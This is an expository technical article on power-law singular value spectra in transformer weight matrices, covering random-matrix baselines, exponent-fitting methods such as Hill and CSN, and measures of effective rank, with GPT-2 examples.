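# Power-Law Singular Value Spectra in Transformer Weight Matrices

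## Weight matrices, singular values and the random baseline

Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models. After training, the singular values of their weight matrices, sorted from largest to smallest, decay slowly and often roughly follow a power law. This pattern is similar across blocks, and some researchers see it as a clue to how a trained network spreads its computation over many directions. Evaluating that interpretation requires a little linear algebra and an understanding of how the same matrices look before training.

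### Singular values

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned numbers, the weights. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any such matrix W as a sum of channels:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each vₖ is a unit input vector, each uₖ is a unit output vector, and each σₖ is a nonnegative gain. Channel k multiplies the input's component along vₖ by σₖ and writes the result along uₖ. The v vectors are mutually perpendicular, and so are the u vectors, so the channels do not interfere. A pair (vₖ, uₖ) is a singular direction, and the list σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … is the singular value spectrum. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero gains, which cannot exceed the matrix's smaller dimension.

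The 2×2 matrix with rows (3, −4) and (8, 6) maps the input (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 10) and the input (0.6, −0.8) to (5, 0). One channel therefore reads along (0.8, 0.6) with gain 10 and writes to the second output, and the other reads along (0.6, −0.8) with gain 5 and writes to the first. Any other input is a mixture of these two directions. The input (1, 0) is 0.8 times the first direction plus 0.6 times the second, so the second output is 0.8 × 10 and the first is 0.6 × 5. The result is (3, 8), which is the first column of the matrix.

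The squared entries sum to 9 + 16 + 64 + 36 = 125, and so do the squared singular values, 100 + 25. This sum is the energy of the matrix. Keeping only the first channel leaves a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (8, 6). This matrix has 80% of the original energy, and no other rank-one matrix is closer to the original in squared error.

If both gains in the example were 10, any two perpendicular reading directions would serve equally well, so the decomposition would not be unique. When the gains are close but not equal, a little noise in the weights rotates the directions into one another. The same noise barely changes the spectrum, so the spectrum can be measured more reliably than the individual directions.

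### The matrices of a transformer block

A transformer keeps one vector for each token (a word or fragment of a word) and updates it through a stack of blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The weight matrices are the linear projections that each layer applies to the stream to get its input, and to its result before adding it back to the stream.

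The attention layer has four weight matrices. The query matrix computes a vector for each token that is compared with the vectors the key matrix computes, and the value matrix computes the information passed between tokens that match. The output matrix writes the result back to the stream. In the MLP, an up-projection matrix maps the stream to a larger set of neurons, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and a down-projection matrix maps back. Many newer models add a gate matrix, the same shape as the up-projection, whose outputs multiply the neurons one by one. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, counts the switch to SwiGLU, a gated design, among the few refinements that separate recent models from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

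GPT-2 small is the standard model to study in this field. Under the default settings in Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and it has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each, so each head has 64 dimensions. Its MLPs are four times as wide as the residual stream and have no gate matrix.

| Matrix in GPT-2 small | Shape (outputs × inputs) | Maximum rank |
|---|---|---|
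| Whole query, key, value or output matrix | 768 × 768 | 768 |
| MLP up-projection | 3,072 × 768 | 768 |
| MLP down-projection | 768 × 3,072 | 768 |
| One head's query, key or value slice | 64 × 768 | 64 |
| One head's output slice | 768 × 64 | 64 |
| One head's QK or OV matrix | 768 × 768 | 64 |

Cutting out one head is simple bookkeeping. The first 64 rows of the whole query matrix belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on; the key and value matrices work the same way. The output matrix divides by columns. Elhage and colleagues showed that multiplying the stacked results of all heads by the whole output matrix gives the same answer as multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding up, so the heads in a layer act independently. (GPT-2's code keeps the query, key and value matrices side by side in a single array, and anyone measuring spectra has to separate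 them first. The joined array has a different spectrum from any of its parts.)

A head's four slices act in pairs. The score that decides how much token i attends to token j is xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, up to a constant scale, so it depends on the query and key slices only through their product W_Qᵀ W_K, the QK matrix. What the head copies from j depends on W_O W_V, the OV matrix. Both products are 768 × 768, but their factors share an inner dimension of 64, so each has at most 64 nonzero singular values out of 768. On a logarithmic plot, the other 704 drop sharply to the level of rounding error. This drop comes from the architecture, not from training, so the plot should stop at rank 64.

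The products are also preferable because their spectra reflect what the head does, while the spectrum of a stored slice depends partly on how training happened to factor the product. Multiplying a head's key slice by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and its query slice by the inverse transpose leaves the QK matrix and the head's behavior unchanged, but can greatly change the spectra of the two slices.

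Many newer models use grouped-query attention, which changes the shapes of the key and value matrices. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp et al., 2023) introduced this method, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head, so the model stores and reloads fewer keys and values as it generates text. The query matrix keeps its size, while the key and value matrices lose rows. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads, and the key and value matrices each measure 1,024 × 4,096. Raschka's *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* calls grouped-query attention the new standard replacement for classic multi-head attention, though some large models, including DeepSeek V3, instead use a method that compresses the stored keys and values. Sharing heads doesn't change the rank limit on a single head's QK and OV matrices, but it does change the random baseline for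 the whole key and value matrices, because that baseline depends on shape.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Before training, a weight matrix holds independent random numbers with mean zero. Each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by a factor proportional to the variance of its weights, so a poor choice of scale makes the signal vanish or explode over many layers. GPT-2's default standard deviation is 0.02, and *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Han, 2025) used the same value for most modules of a GPT-2-style model trained from scratch.

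Such a matrix has a very predictable spectrum. Let N be its longer side, M its shorter side and τ the standard deviation of its entries. In 1967 Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved that as M and N grow in a fixed ratio, the singular values fill the interval between two edges,

σ₋ = τ(√N − √M) and σ₊ = τ(√N + √M),

with density

ρ(σ) = √[(σ₊² − σ²)(σ² − σ₋²)] / (π τ² M σ)

inside it and zero outside. The entries need not be Gaussian; independence, mean zero and a finite common variance are enough. A rough argument shows where the edges come from. Each of the M rows holds N random numbers, so its length is close to τ√N. If N is far larger than M, the rows are nearly perpendicular and every gain sits near τ√N. The √M term measures how far accidental overlaps between rows push the gains apart.

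For GPT-2 small at initialization, with τ = 0.02, the arithmetic gives:

- a whole query matrix (768 × 768) has singular values from 0 to 1.11;
- an MLP up-projection (3,072 × 768) has them from 0.55 to 1.66;
- a single head's query slice (64 × 768) has them from 0.39 to 0.71.

The law does not apply directly to a QK or OV matrix, because the entries of a product are not independent, but it still bounds the matrix's singular values. The 64 nonzero singular values of a newly initialized QK matrix must lie between 0.39² and 0.71², or roughly 0.16 and 0.51. Researchers can get a more precise baseline by multiplying random matrices of the right shapes and computing the singular values of the product.

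This baseline divides the spectrum of a trained matrix into a bulk between the two edges and outliers beyond them. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) takes outliers as a sign of learned structure, and a spectrum that still fits the law as a sign that the matrix has stayed close to its random start. The abstract of its NeurIPS version calls the random prediction a "zero information hypothesis". Outliers can occur at the top of any spectrum, but at the bottom only in rectangular matrices, because the lower edge of a square matrix is zero and no singular value can fall below it. Grouped-query attention makes the key and value matrices rectangular, so they can have outliers below the lower edge.

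Placing the edges on a trained matrix takes care because τ changes during training. Han tracked the query, key and value weights of the 12-block model through training and found that their standard deviations grew, sharply in the lower blocks and more slowly in the higher ones, so the initial 0.02 no longer applies. Staats and colleagues instead use the measured variance of each matrix. That is reasonable for a matrix with few outliers, but large outliers add to the variance and raise the estimated upper edge. If they hold half the energy, the estimated edge is about 1.4 times too high, and some real outliers are counted as part of the bulk. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the noise from the median squared singular value, which a few large values barely affect. The median needs a correction factor that depends on the matrix's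 shape, since in a square random matrix it is about 0.65 times the mean. The paper describes its threshold as approximate, because trained weights are not random Gaussian matrices and may have heavy-tailed spectra.

The upper edge of the bulk separates learned structure from noise imperfectly. A learned channel with a modest gain can fall inside the bulk, and if the entries include many extreme values, gains can exceed the edge without any structure at all. Randomly shuffling the entries of the trained matrix is a good check on the second problem, since it keeps every weight and destroys every pattern among them. A histogram of trained weights can look almost perfectly Gaussian while the spectrum looks nothing like the Marchenko–Pastur law, because the spectrum depends on how the weights are arranged, which a histogram doesn't show.

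### Reading a rank plot

Papers on random matrices usually show a spectrum as a histogram, with the bulk as a hump and the outliers to its right. The power-law claim comes from a rank plot, which shows each singular value σₖ against its rank k on logarithmic axes, with the largest value at the left. The two plots contain the same information, since the rank of a value is the number of values at least as large.

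On log-log axes, a power law σₖ = C·k^(−s) is a straight line with slope −s, where s is the rank exponent, because log σₖ = log C − s·log k. An exponential decay σₖ = C·e^(−ck) is a curve whose slope at rank k is −ck, so it starts almost flat and gets steadily steeper. It becomes a straight line if only the vertical axis is logarithmic, which makes a quick test. The curve for a random matrix also starts out nearly flat. If the matrix is square, the curve drops sharply at the last ranks because the smallest singular values are close to zero. If one side is four times the other, as in an MLP, the curve falls only to a third of its maximum.

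The table gives the numbers for 768 singular values. The power law has an illustrative exponent of 0.5, the exponential has the same first and last values as the power law, and the values in the random columns are fractions of the upper edge.

| Rank k | Power law, s = 0.5 | Exponential | Random, square | Random, 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
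| 100 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 384 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 768 | 0.04 | 0.04 | about 0.0005 | 0.34 |

The first ten ranks distinguish the power-law curve from the other three. By rank 10, it has lost two thirds of its height, while the others have lost at most 5%. A steep, straight start on a rank plot is therefore a real departure from randomness, and adjusting τ cannot remove it, because τ only shifts the random curve up or down.

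The right-hand end is easier to misread. Logarithmic axes give the first ten ranks about 35% of the width and the second half of the spectrum, 384 values, only about 10%. A sudden drop there, like the one in published plots of GPT-2's matrices, can look like a minor flaw at the end of a long straight line even if it involves a large share of the singular values. A single head has only 64 values, which span less than two factors of ten in rank, and over that range a gentle power law and a gentle exponential are hard to tell apart by eye.

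## Fitting a power law to a spectrum

The slope of a rank plot summarizes a spectrum in one number that researchers can compare across layers and models. But two papers can report different numbers for the same slope, and every method of measuring the slope gives a number even when the plot is not straight.

### Rank exponent and density exponent

A rank plot gives the rank exponent s in σ_k = C·k^(−s). Papers that draw on random matrix theory usually work with the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values λ = σ², and describe the upper tail of their density as ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), where α is the density exponent.

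To get from s to α, square the power law, which gives λ_k = C²·k^(−2s). The rank k counts the eigenvalues at least as large as λ_k, so solving for k gives the number of eigenvalues above any level λ:

n(λ) = (λ/C²)^(−1/(2s)).

The density is the rate at which this count shrinks as λ rises:

ρ(λ) = −dn/dλ ∝ λ^(−1/(2s) − 1).

Hence α = 1 + 1/(2s), or equivalently s = 1/(2(α − 1)). A steep spectrum has a large s and a small α.

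| Rank exponent s | Density exponent α | 1/s | Fall in σ from rank 1 to rank 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 768-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 28-fold |
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 | 5.3-fold |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.8-fold |
| 0.1 | 6 | 10 | 1.9-fold |

The table includes a 1/s column because some papers call this quantity α. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter et al., 2026) writes the power law as σ_k ∝ k^(−1/α). This α equals the density exponent only when both are 2. One criterion for selecting layers in an experiment in the paper is a fitted α below 2.5, which corresponds to s above 0.4 and a density exponent below 2.25. A reader who mistook 2.5 for a density exponent would get s = 0.33.

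*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) compares trained matrices with random ones whose entries have a power-law tail, with density falling as x^(−1−μ). For μ below 4, the eigenvalues of a very large matrix of this kind have α = 1 + μ/2, so μ equals 1/s. Fitting the density of σ instead of λ gives an exponent of 1 + 1/s, or 2α − 1, so an α of 2 becomes 3.

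### A straight line on logarithmic axes

The obvious way to measure s is to fit a line to log σ_k against log k by ordinary least squares over a chosen range of ranks. The slope of the line is −s.

The fitted exponent depends heavily on the range of ranks. The regression gives every point the same weight, and 692 of 768 ranks lie between 77 and 768, so a fit to the whole spectrum mostly describes the last factor of ten in rank and is little affected by the steep start. Sampling the curve at logarithmically spaced ranks gives each stretch of the logarithmic axis equal weight, and generally gives a different exponent unless the curve is straight.

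Statisticians also distrust line fits because they can give biased exponents and understate the error. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 10,000 random values from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5 and tried to recover the exponent. A line through a log-log histogram gave 1.39 with equal-width bins and 1.19 with bins of growing width. A line through the ranked values gave 2.487, but the actual error was more than forty times the regression's estimate of 0.0003. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, also found line fits biased and recommended maximum likelihood instead.

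A high R², the share of the variance that the fitted line explains, is also weak evidence for a power law. Clauset and colleagues point out that a log-normal distribution can follow a power law closely over many orders of magnitude and produce a high R². A low R² counts against a power law, but R² is rarely low, whatever the true curve.

### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator avoids regression. If values above some threshold follow a power law with density exponent α, the logarithm of each value's ratio to the threshold has an average of 1/(α − 1). To estimate α, one can therefore average those logarithms, invert the average and add 1. With the eigenvalues in descending order and the top m in the window, the formula is

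α = 1 + m / [ln(λ₁/λ_{m+1}) + ln(λ₂/λ_{m+1}) + … + ln(λ_m/λ_{m+1})].

The estimate of the rank exponent s is the average of ln(σ_i/σ_{m+1}) over the top m singular values. It uses only the top m + 1 values, so smaller ones do not affect it.

The user must choose m. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, follow earlier work in using the top half of each matrix's eigenvalues. They obtain a density exponent of about 2.85, or an s of about 0.27, for both Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which others made by training Llama 3.1 further. They acknowledge that more principled estimators exist, but found Hill's estimator more stable and easier to run on large collections of models.

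Fitting a fixed fraction of the singular values, such as the top half, makes results reproducible, but it includes those values whether or not they lie on a straight stretch of the log–log plot. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, the top-half Hill estimate is about 2.1 for a large square matrix of independent random numbers and about 3.45 for one four times as long as it is wide, although neither spectrum is a power law. Because shape alone can change the estimate by more than 1, a Hill exponent means little without the value for a random matrix of the same shape.

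### The Clauset–Shalizi–Newman method and WeightWatcher

Clauset and colleagues let the data choose the window. Their method, often abbreviated to CSN, works as follows for a list of eigenvalues:

1. Take one eigenvalue as a candidate threshold λ_min and discard everything below it.
2. Estimate α from the n values that remain by maximum likelihood, that is, by finding the exponent under which those values would have been most probable. The solution is α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min), which is equivalent to the Hill formula.
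3. Compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance D, the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution of the remaining values and that of the fitted power law.
4. Repeat for every candidate, and keep the threshold with the smallest D together with its α.

A threshold set too low admits values that don't follow the power law, which increases D, while one set too high leaves few values, whose random scatter also increases D. In simulations with a known threshold, Clauset and colleagues found that the error in the estimated α grew quickly as they lowered the threshold below the true value, but only slowly as they raised it above.

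WeightWatcher, an open-source tool, applies this method to neural networks. Charles Martin and colleagues developed it around heavy-tailed self-regularization (HTSR), Martin and Mahoney's theory that good training pushes weight spectra towards power-law tails. According to Martin and Hinrichs's *SETOL* (2025), the tool computes the singular values of each layer's weight matrix, squares them, and estimates α and the start of the tail jointly with the Python package powerlaw. KDnuggets' *Power Laws in Deep Learning* (2018) shows the short powerlaw call, which passes in the eigenvalues, sets the upper limit to the largest, and reads off α and D. The tool needs no training or test data and can average its results over a model's layers. Martin's *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) still uses the CSN fit, and its examples include recent scans of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS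 models.

According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), under HTSR an α between 2 and 4 suggests a well-regularized layer, an α below 2 suggests overfitting, and an α above 4 suggests a nearly random layer. These ranges are for the CSN fit and don't carry over to the Hill estimator, because the top-half Hill estimate for a random square matrix falls inside the "well-regularized" range. Zhang and colleagues interpret their Hill exponents in the opposite direction, associating larger values with "over-trained" layers and smaller ones with "under-trained" layers.

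Choosing the window automatically does not always give a clear answer. Martin and Hinrichs plot D against the threshold for the last dense layer of VGG19, an image classifier, and find two nearly equal minima. They label one the good fit and the other the bad fit, and say that such near-ties are not uncommon in real spectra. A small change in the weights could move the reported α from its value at one minimum to its value at the other. According to the documentation of agpy, a separate Python implementation, several local minima may mean the data follow a broken power law, with different slopes in different ranges, or some other function. Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012), in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, cite evidence that the CSN procedure can reject a power law even for simulated data that follow one, and propose a simpler rule for choosing the threshold.

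The method also works only for some exponents. Martin and Mahoney tested it on random matrices with power-law entries, for which the correct exponent is known from theory, and concluded that it is reasonably accurate for α between about 1.5 and 3.5, which corresponds to s between about 1 and 0.2. When α is larger, the tail falls off too fast to measure. When μ exceeds 4, the spectrum of a very large matrix approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has no power-law tail, yet in Martin and Hinrichs's simulations the fitted α levels off at a finite value that depends on the matrix's shape. They regard an α above 6 as uninformative for matrices of the size they tested. They also report that α lies between 2 and 6 in 80–90% of the layers of large, well-trained networks, though much of that range is above Martin and Mahoney's limit of 3.5.

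### A worked example with 64 values

Two made-up spectra show how these estimators behave on 64 singular values, the number in a single GPT-2 small head. One is a power law, σ_k = k^(−1/2), so s = 0.5 and α = 2. The other is an exponential, σ_k = e^(−k/33). From the first value to the last, the power law falls by a factor of 8 and the exponential by a factor of 6.7.

The Hill estimator with the top 32 values uses the logarithm of each value's ratio to the 33rd. For the power law λ_i = 1/i, these logarithms are ln(33/i). They sum to 30.33, which gives α = 1 + 32/30.33, or about 2.06. The estimate is slightly above the true exponent of 2 because the window holds a finite number of values. For the exponential λ_i ∝ e^(−2i/33), the logarithms are 2(33 − i)/33. They sum to (2/33) × (32 + 31 + … + 1) = (2/33) × 528 = 32, so α = 1 + 32/32 = 2 exactly, which is closer to the power law's true exponent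 than the estimate from the power law itself.

Changing the window separates them:

| Window | Line fit, s: power law | Line fit, s: exponential | Hill, α: power law | Hill, α: exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 4.67 |
| Top 16 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 2.09 | 2.94 |
| Top 32 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Whole spectrum | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.03 | 1.52 |

(The Hill estimator needs one value as its reference, so its last row averages over 63 values.)

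The power-law estimates barely change across windows, while the exponential's s rises more than fivefold and its α falls from 4.67 to 1.52. Any of these values could look plausible in a paper. The line fit and the Hill estimator also give different results for the exponential on the same window. For the top 32 values, the line fit's s of 0.31 converts to an α of 2.64, while Hill gives 2.00. Comparing windows and comparing estimators are both quick checks, and a spectrum that fails either one doesn't have a single exponent. R² is less useful, since the line through all 64 values of the exponential accounts for 82% of the variance in log σ even though the curve bends along its whole length.

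The CSN method does no better on the exponential. Its KS distance falls slowly as the tail grows, from 0.18 with 16 values to 0.16 with all 64, so the method keeps all the values and returns α = 1.52. That would count as "very heavy-tailed" in Martin and Hinrichs's classification. For the power law it also keeps all the values and returns α = 2.05, but with a KS distance of about 0.02. The poor fit on the exponential therefore shows in the KS distance but not in α alone. Judging whether a KS distance is too large, or whether another curve fits better, requires the goodness-of-fit and likelihood-ratio tests that *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) applied to layers of image classifiers.

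The exponential gives misleading results because exponential decay in rank spreads the eigenvalues evenly along a logarithmic axis. Their density is therefore proportional to 1/λ, and a log-log histogram of them is a straight line with slope −1. The density exponent α of a rank power law approaches 1 as s grows without bound but never reaches it. Clauset and colleagues note that a distribution with an exponent of 1 or less needs an upper cutoff and a different estimator. A maximum-likelihood fit with cutoffs at both ends of this spectrum returns exactly 1. The source code of the powerlaw package on GitHub includes an option for a density that ends at an upper limit, but the option is off by default.

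### Choices that change the exponent

Rescaling a matrix doesn't change the exponent, since it only moves the curve up or down. Papers can therefore normalize differently without affecting the result. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) uses the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, while Martin and Mahoney (2018) didn't divide by N. But a researcher who sets the start of the tail at a value of λ, rather than at a rank or fraction, has to rescale that value along with the matrix. Zhang and colleagues point out that reordering the neurons or rotating the input or output space also leaves the exponent unchanged.

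The fitted exponent depends on which matrix is decomposed. Shihab and colleagues decompose attention weights head by head but keep each MLP matrix whole, which matches how a transformer uses them. WeightWatcher's basic unit is the layer's stored matrix, and stacking heads of different strengths mixes their spectra into one. An exponent fitted to a whole query matrix therefore describes something different from one fitted to a single head's query slice. A head's QK matrix is a product of its query and key slices. If both slices followed power laws with s = 0.5 and their singular directions lined up exactly, the product would have s = 1. Without that alignment, no such simple rule holds, so the product needs its own decomposition.

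Many recent models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on the token's position. The effective QK matrix therefore contains a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so Shihab and colleagues treat each distance as having its own QK matrix with its own singular values. Multiplying the query and key slices without the rotation gives the spectrum for distance zero.

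Fitting a spectrum also requires deciding whether to include the sharp drop at the last ranks. Some of the drop may be rounding error, which Shihab and colleagues remove by counting only singular values of at least one millionth of the largest. That rule removes the 704 spurious values of a 768 × 768 QK matrix but keeps small values that are real, such as those at the end of a square random matrix. These remaining small values can distort a line fit because they lie where the points are densest. If the last four values of the 64-value power law were ten times smaller, a line fit to the whole spectrum would give s = 0.67 instead of 0.5, while the Hill estimate from the top 32 would not change. Leaving out the last ranks is reasonable if the paper states how many it left out and what fraction of the spectrum that is.

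Small matrices are harder to fit because no method can add data. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 values for a reliable α when the threshold is already known, and found that choosing the threshold well required about 1,000 values in the tail. The top half of a GPT-2 head's spectrum has only 32 singular values. A whole GPT-2 small matrix has 768, so even a tail covering the entire spectrum would fall short of 1,000. A matrix from a 4,096-dimensional model could have a tail that long. According to PyPI's *Weight Watcher* page, an early release of WeightWatcher had a default minimum matrix size of 50, low enough to include a 64-dimensional head.

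For n independent values, the standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√n. With 32 values and α = 2, the standard error is 0.18, which corresponds to s = 0.5 ± about 0.09. The top-half Hill estimates for the two spectra in the worked example differ by far less than this.

That formula assumes that eigenvalues are independent random draws, which they are not. In a random matrix, neighboring eigenvalues repel one another and are spaced much more evenly than independent draws would be. The formula therefore tends to overstate the random scatter. It also leaves out the error from choosing the wrong window or the wrong curve, which was much larger in the example. The bootstrap that Clauset and colleagues propose for estimating uncertainty has a similar weakness because it resamples the observed values with replacement, which creates exact ties that a trained matrix almost never has. Training the same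 model again from a different random start and repeating the fit directly measures how much the exponent varies, but few groups can afford to do this for a large language model.

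## What the decay rate says about how many directions a matrix uses

Many researchers take the slow decay of trained spectra as a sign that a network distributes its computation. This can mean three things. A matrix's action may be spread over many singular directions instead of a few. The matrices in every layer may have spectra of the same shape. Or a spectrum may have no natural cut-off between signal and noise. Any of these can be true without the others, and the exponent is relevant to each in a different way.

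### How widely a power law spreads its energy

Channel k holds σ_k² of a matrix's energy. If inputs point in all directions equally often, the same numbers give each channel's average contribution to the squared length of the output, so energy is a reasonable first measure of how much a matrix uses a direction. For a power law σ_k = k^(−s) with n singular values, the top m directions hold a share of

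(1 + 2^(−2s) + … + m^(−2s)) / (1 + 2^(−2s) + … + n^(−2s)).

The participation ratio, (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, summarizes all the energy shares as a single count of directions. It equals M when M directions hold equal energy and the rest hold none. The table gives both measures for 1,024 singular values, along with the stable rank and effective rank, which are defined below.

| Spectrum | Share of top ten | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
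|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1 (α = 6) | 2% | 319 | 966 | 999 |
| s = 1/4 (α = 3) | 8% | 63 | 521 | 805 |
| s = 1/2 (α = 2) | 39% | 7.5 | 34 | 182 |
| s = 1 (α = 1.5) | 94% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Random, square | 4% | 256 | 512 | 621 |

A power-law spectrum can therefore be spread over many directions or concentrated in a few. About half the directions matter when the decay exponent s is 1/4, but only two or three matter when s = 1.

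When s is above 1/2, the sum of k^(−2s) converges, so the top ten directions keep a nearly fixed share of the energy however large the matrix gets. When s is below 1/2, the sum grows roughly as n^(1−2s), and the share of any fixed number of directions shrinks towards zero. At exactly 1/2, the sum grows like the logarithm of n, so the share also shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. With about a million singular values instead of 1,024, the top ten would still hold 94% of the energy at s = 1, compared with 20% at s = 1/2 and 0.25% at s = 1/4.

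The line at s = 1/2 corresponds to a density exponent of α = 2, which Martin and Hinrichs call a critical value because, they say, the variance of the density becomes infinite below it. For the eigenvalues λ, however, the mean, or energy per direction, becomes infinite there. The variance of λ already becomes infinite at α = 3, or s = 1/4, where the participation ratio also changes behavior. The ratio is a fixed fraction of the width below s = 1/4, grows more slowly than the width between 1/4 and 1/2, and stops growing above 1/2. Shihab and colleagues therefore compute it at a head's actual width instead of relying on a universal threshold for the exponent. At s = 1/2, for instance, it is 14 for 64 singular values and 34 for 1,024.

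Martin and Hinrichs associate well-trained layers with α from 2 to 6, which corresponds to s from 0.5 down to 0.1. Over most of that range, the matrix's energy is spread widely across directions. "Heavy-tailed" refers to values far beyond the edge of the random baseline. The term suggests concentrated energy, but when α is above 2 these values are too few to hold most of the energy of a large matrix.

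For GPT-2, *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) reports average fitted exponents of 3.82 for the medium model, 3.97 for the large one and 3.81 for the largest, which correspond to s of about 0.17 to 0.18. If all 1,024 singular values of a matrix followed α = 3.82, the top ten would hold between 4% and 5% of the energy and the participation ratio would be about 790. The energy and participation figures illustrate the exponent and are not measurements of GPT-2, because the fit covers only the tail above a chosen threshold.

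HTSR supports the idea of spread less than these numbers suggest. Martin and Hinrichs report that smaller exponents between 2 and 6 tend to go with better models, and they hold that the parts of a layer responsible for generalization are concentrated in the large singular values of the tail. On their account, a better-trained matrix puts more of its energy in fewer directions.

A square matrix with independent random entries has a participation ratio of 0.5 of its width (Clark, Marschall and colleagues, 2024, *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*). For 1,024 singular values that is 512, while the power law with s = 1/4 gives 521, so the participation ratio alone is not enough to distinguish a trained matrix with that spectrum from an untrained one. The two do differ at the top of the spectrum, where the largest direction holds 1.6% of the energy in the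 power law and 0.4% in the random matrix. The random baseline also depends on the matrix's shape. A random matrix four times as long as it is wide has a participation ratio of 0.8 of its shorter side.

### Stable rank and effective rank

The stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the largest direction, Σσ²/σ₁². Xu (2026) uses it in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* to bound the energy a low-rank approximation can keep, since k directions can hold at most k/(stable rank) of the total. At s = 1/4, this bound is 16% for the top ten directions, twice the share they actually hold.

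The effective rank is the exponential of the spectral entropy. With p_k for the share of the energy in direction k, it is

exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k).

The stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank all equal M when M directions share the energy equally. Otherwise the stable rank is the smallest of the three and the effective rank the largest, because the stable rank depends heavily on the largest singular value, while the entropy in the effective rank gives more weight to the many small ones.

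Suppose one of 1,024 directions holds half the energy and the other 1,023 share the rest equally. The stable rank is 2, the participation ratio is 4 and the effective rank is 64. Whether this matrix uses two directions or 64 depends on whether one cares about the dominant direction or about all the others. Real matrices can be as lopsided. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) measured GPT-2's attention patterns, not its weights, on passages of 1,024 tokens and found a median stable rank of 1.18 and a median effective rank of 314.

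Training can also change the measures by very different amounts. Martin and Mahoney trained a small image classifier and followed a 512 × 512 layer. Its stable rank fell by about half, because its largest eigenvalue roughly doubled while the total energy barely changed. Its entropy, as a fraction of the maximum, fell only from about 0.92 to just under 0.91, which corresponds to an effective rank falling from about 311, the value for a random matrix of that size, to about 290. Training had added a handful of outliers above an otherwise unchanged bulk, and these affected the stable rank much more than the effective rank.

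"Effective rank" has other definitions, which can give very different numbers:

- Some papers compute the entropy from σ instead of σ². The matrix with one dominant direction then has an effective rank of about 950 instead of 64. For a power law, the change has the same effect as halving s, so σ_k = 1/k scores 182 instead of 5.
- *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) counts the singular values needed to hold 99% of the energy. In the attention matrices of a 12-layer model, this count fell from about 590 at the start of training to between 550 and 575 after 30,000 steps. A random 768 × 768 matrix needs about 592, so the starting figure is what noise would give at that width.

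The 99% count and the participation ratio can rank two spectra in opposite orders. Of 1,024 singular values, a power law with s = 1/2 needs about 950 to reach 99%, and a random square matrix needs about 790. The power law is therefore more spread out by the 99% count, although its participation ratio is fifteen times smaller.

Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, give a practical reason for preferring the entropy of σ as the basis for effective rank. When they cut each weight matrix of a language model down to that rank, the model kept its quality, but cutting further damaged it sharply. The stable rank gave no such threshold, since it can stay near one while many directions remain active. However, they had trained this model with a penalty that subtracts an equal amount from every singular value, which drives the small ones towards zero. An ordinarily trained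 model may have no such clear threshold.

Published measurements of attention heads also disagree. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) decomposed the QK matrices of every head in five models. In Mistral-7B, the largest direction held a median of 4% of the energy, and a head needed 66 of its 128 directions to reach 90%. A top share of 4% implies a participation ratio of at least 25. Shihab and colleagues report a median participation ratio of 6.9 for a version of the same model, and between 5.5 and 7.4 across four models. They measured only layers selected for steep fitted exponents and unusually large top singular values, while Lee's medians cover all heads. This selection probably explains part of the gap, but it may not explain a difference of more than threefold.

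### The same profile in many matrices

*basic facts about language model internals 1*, a 2023 post from the AI company Conjecture, plots the spectra of all blocks of GPT-2 medium together and reports that most are approximately equal. This similarity does not establish that the layers contribute equally to the model's computation.

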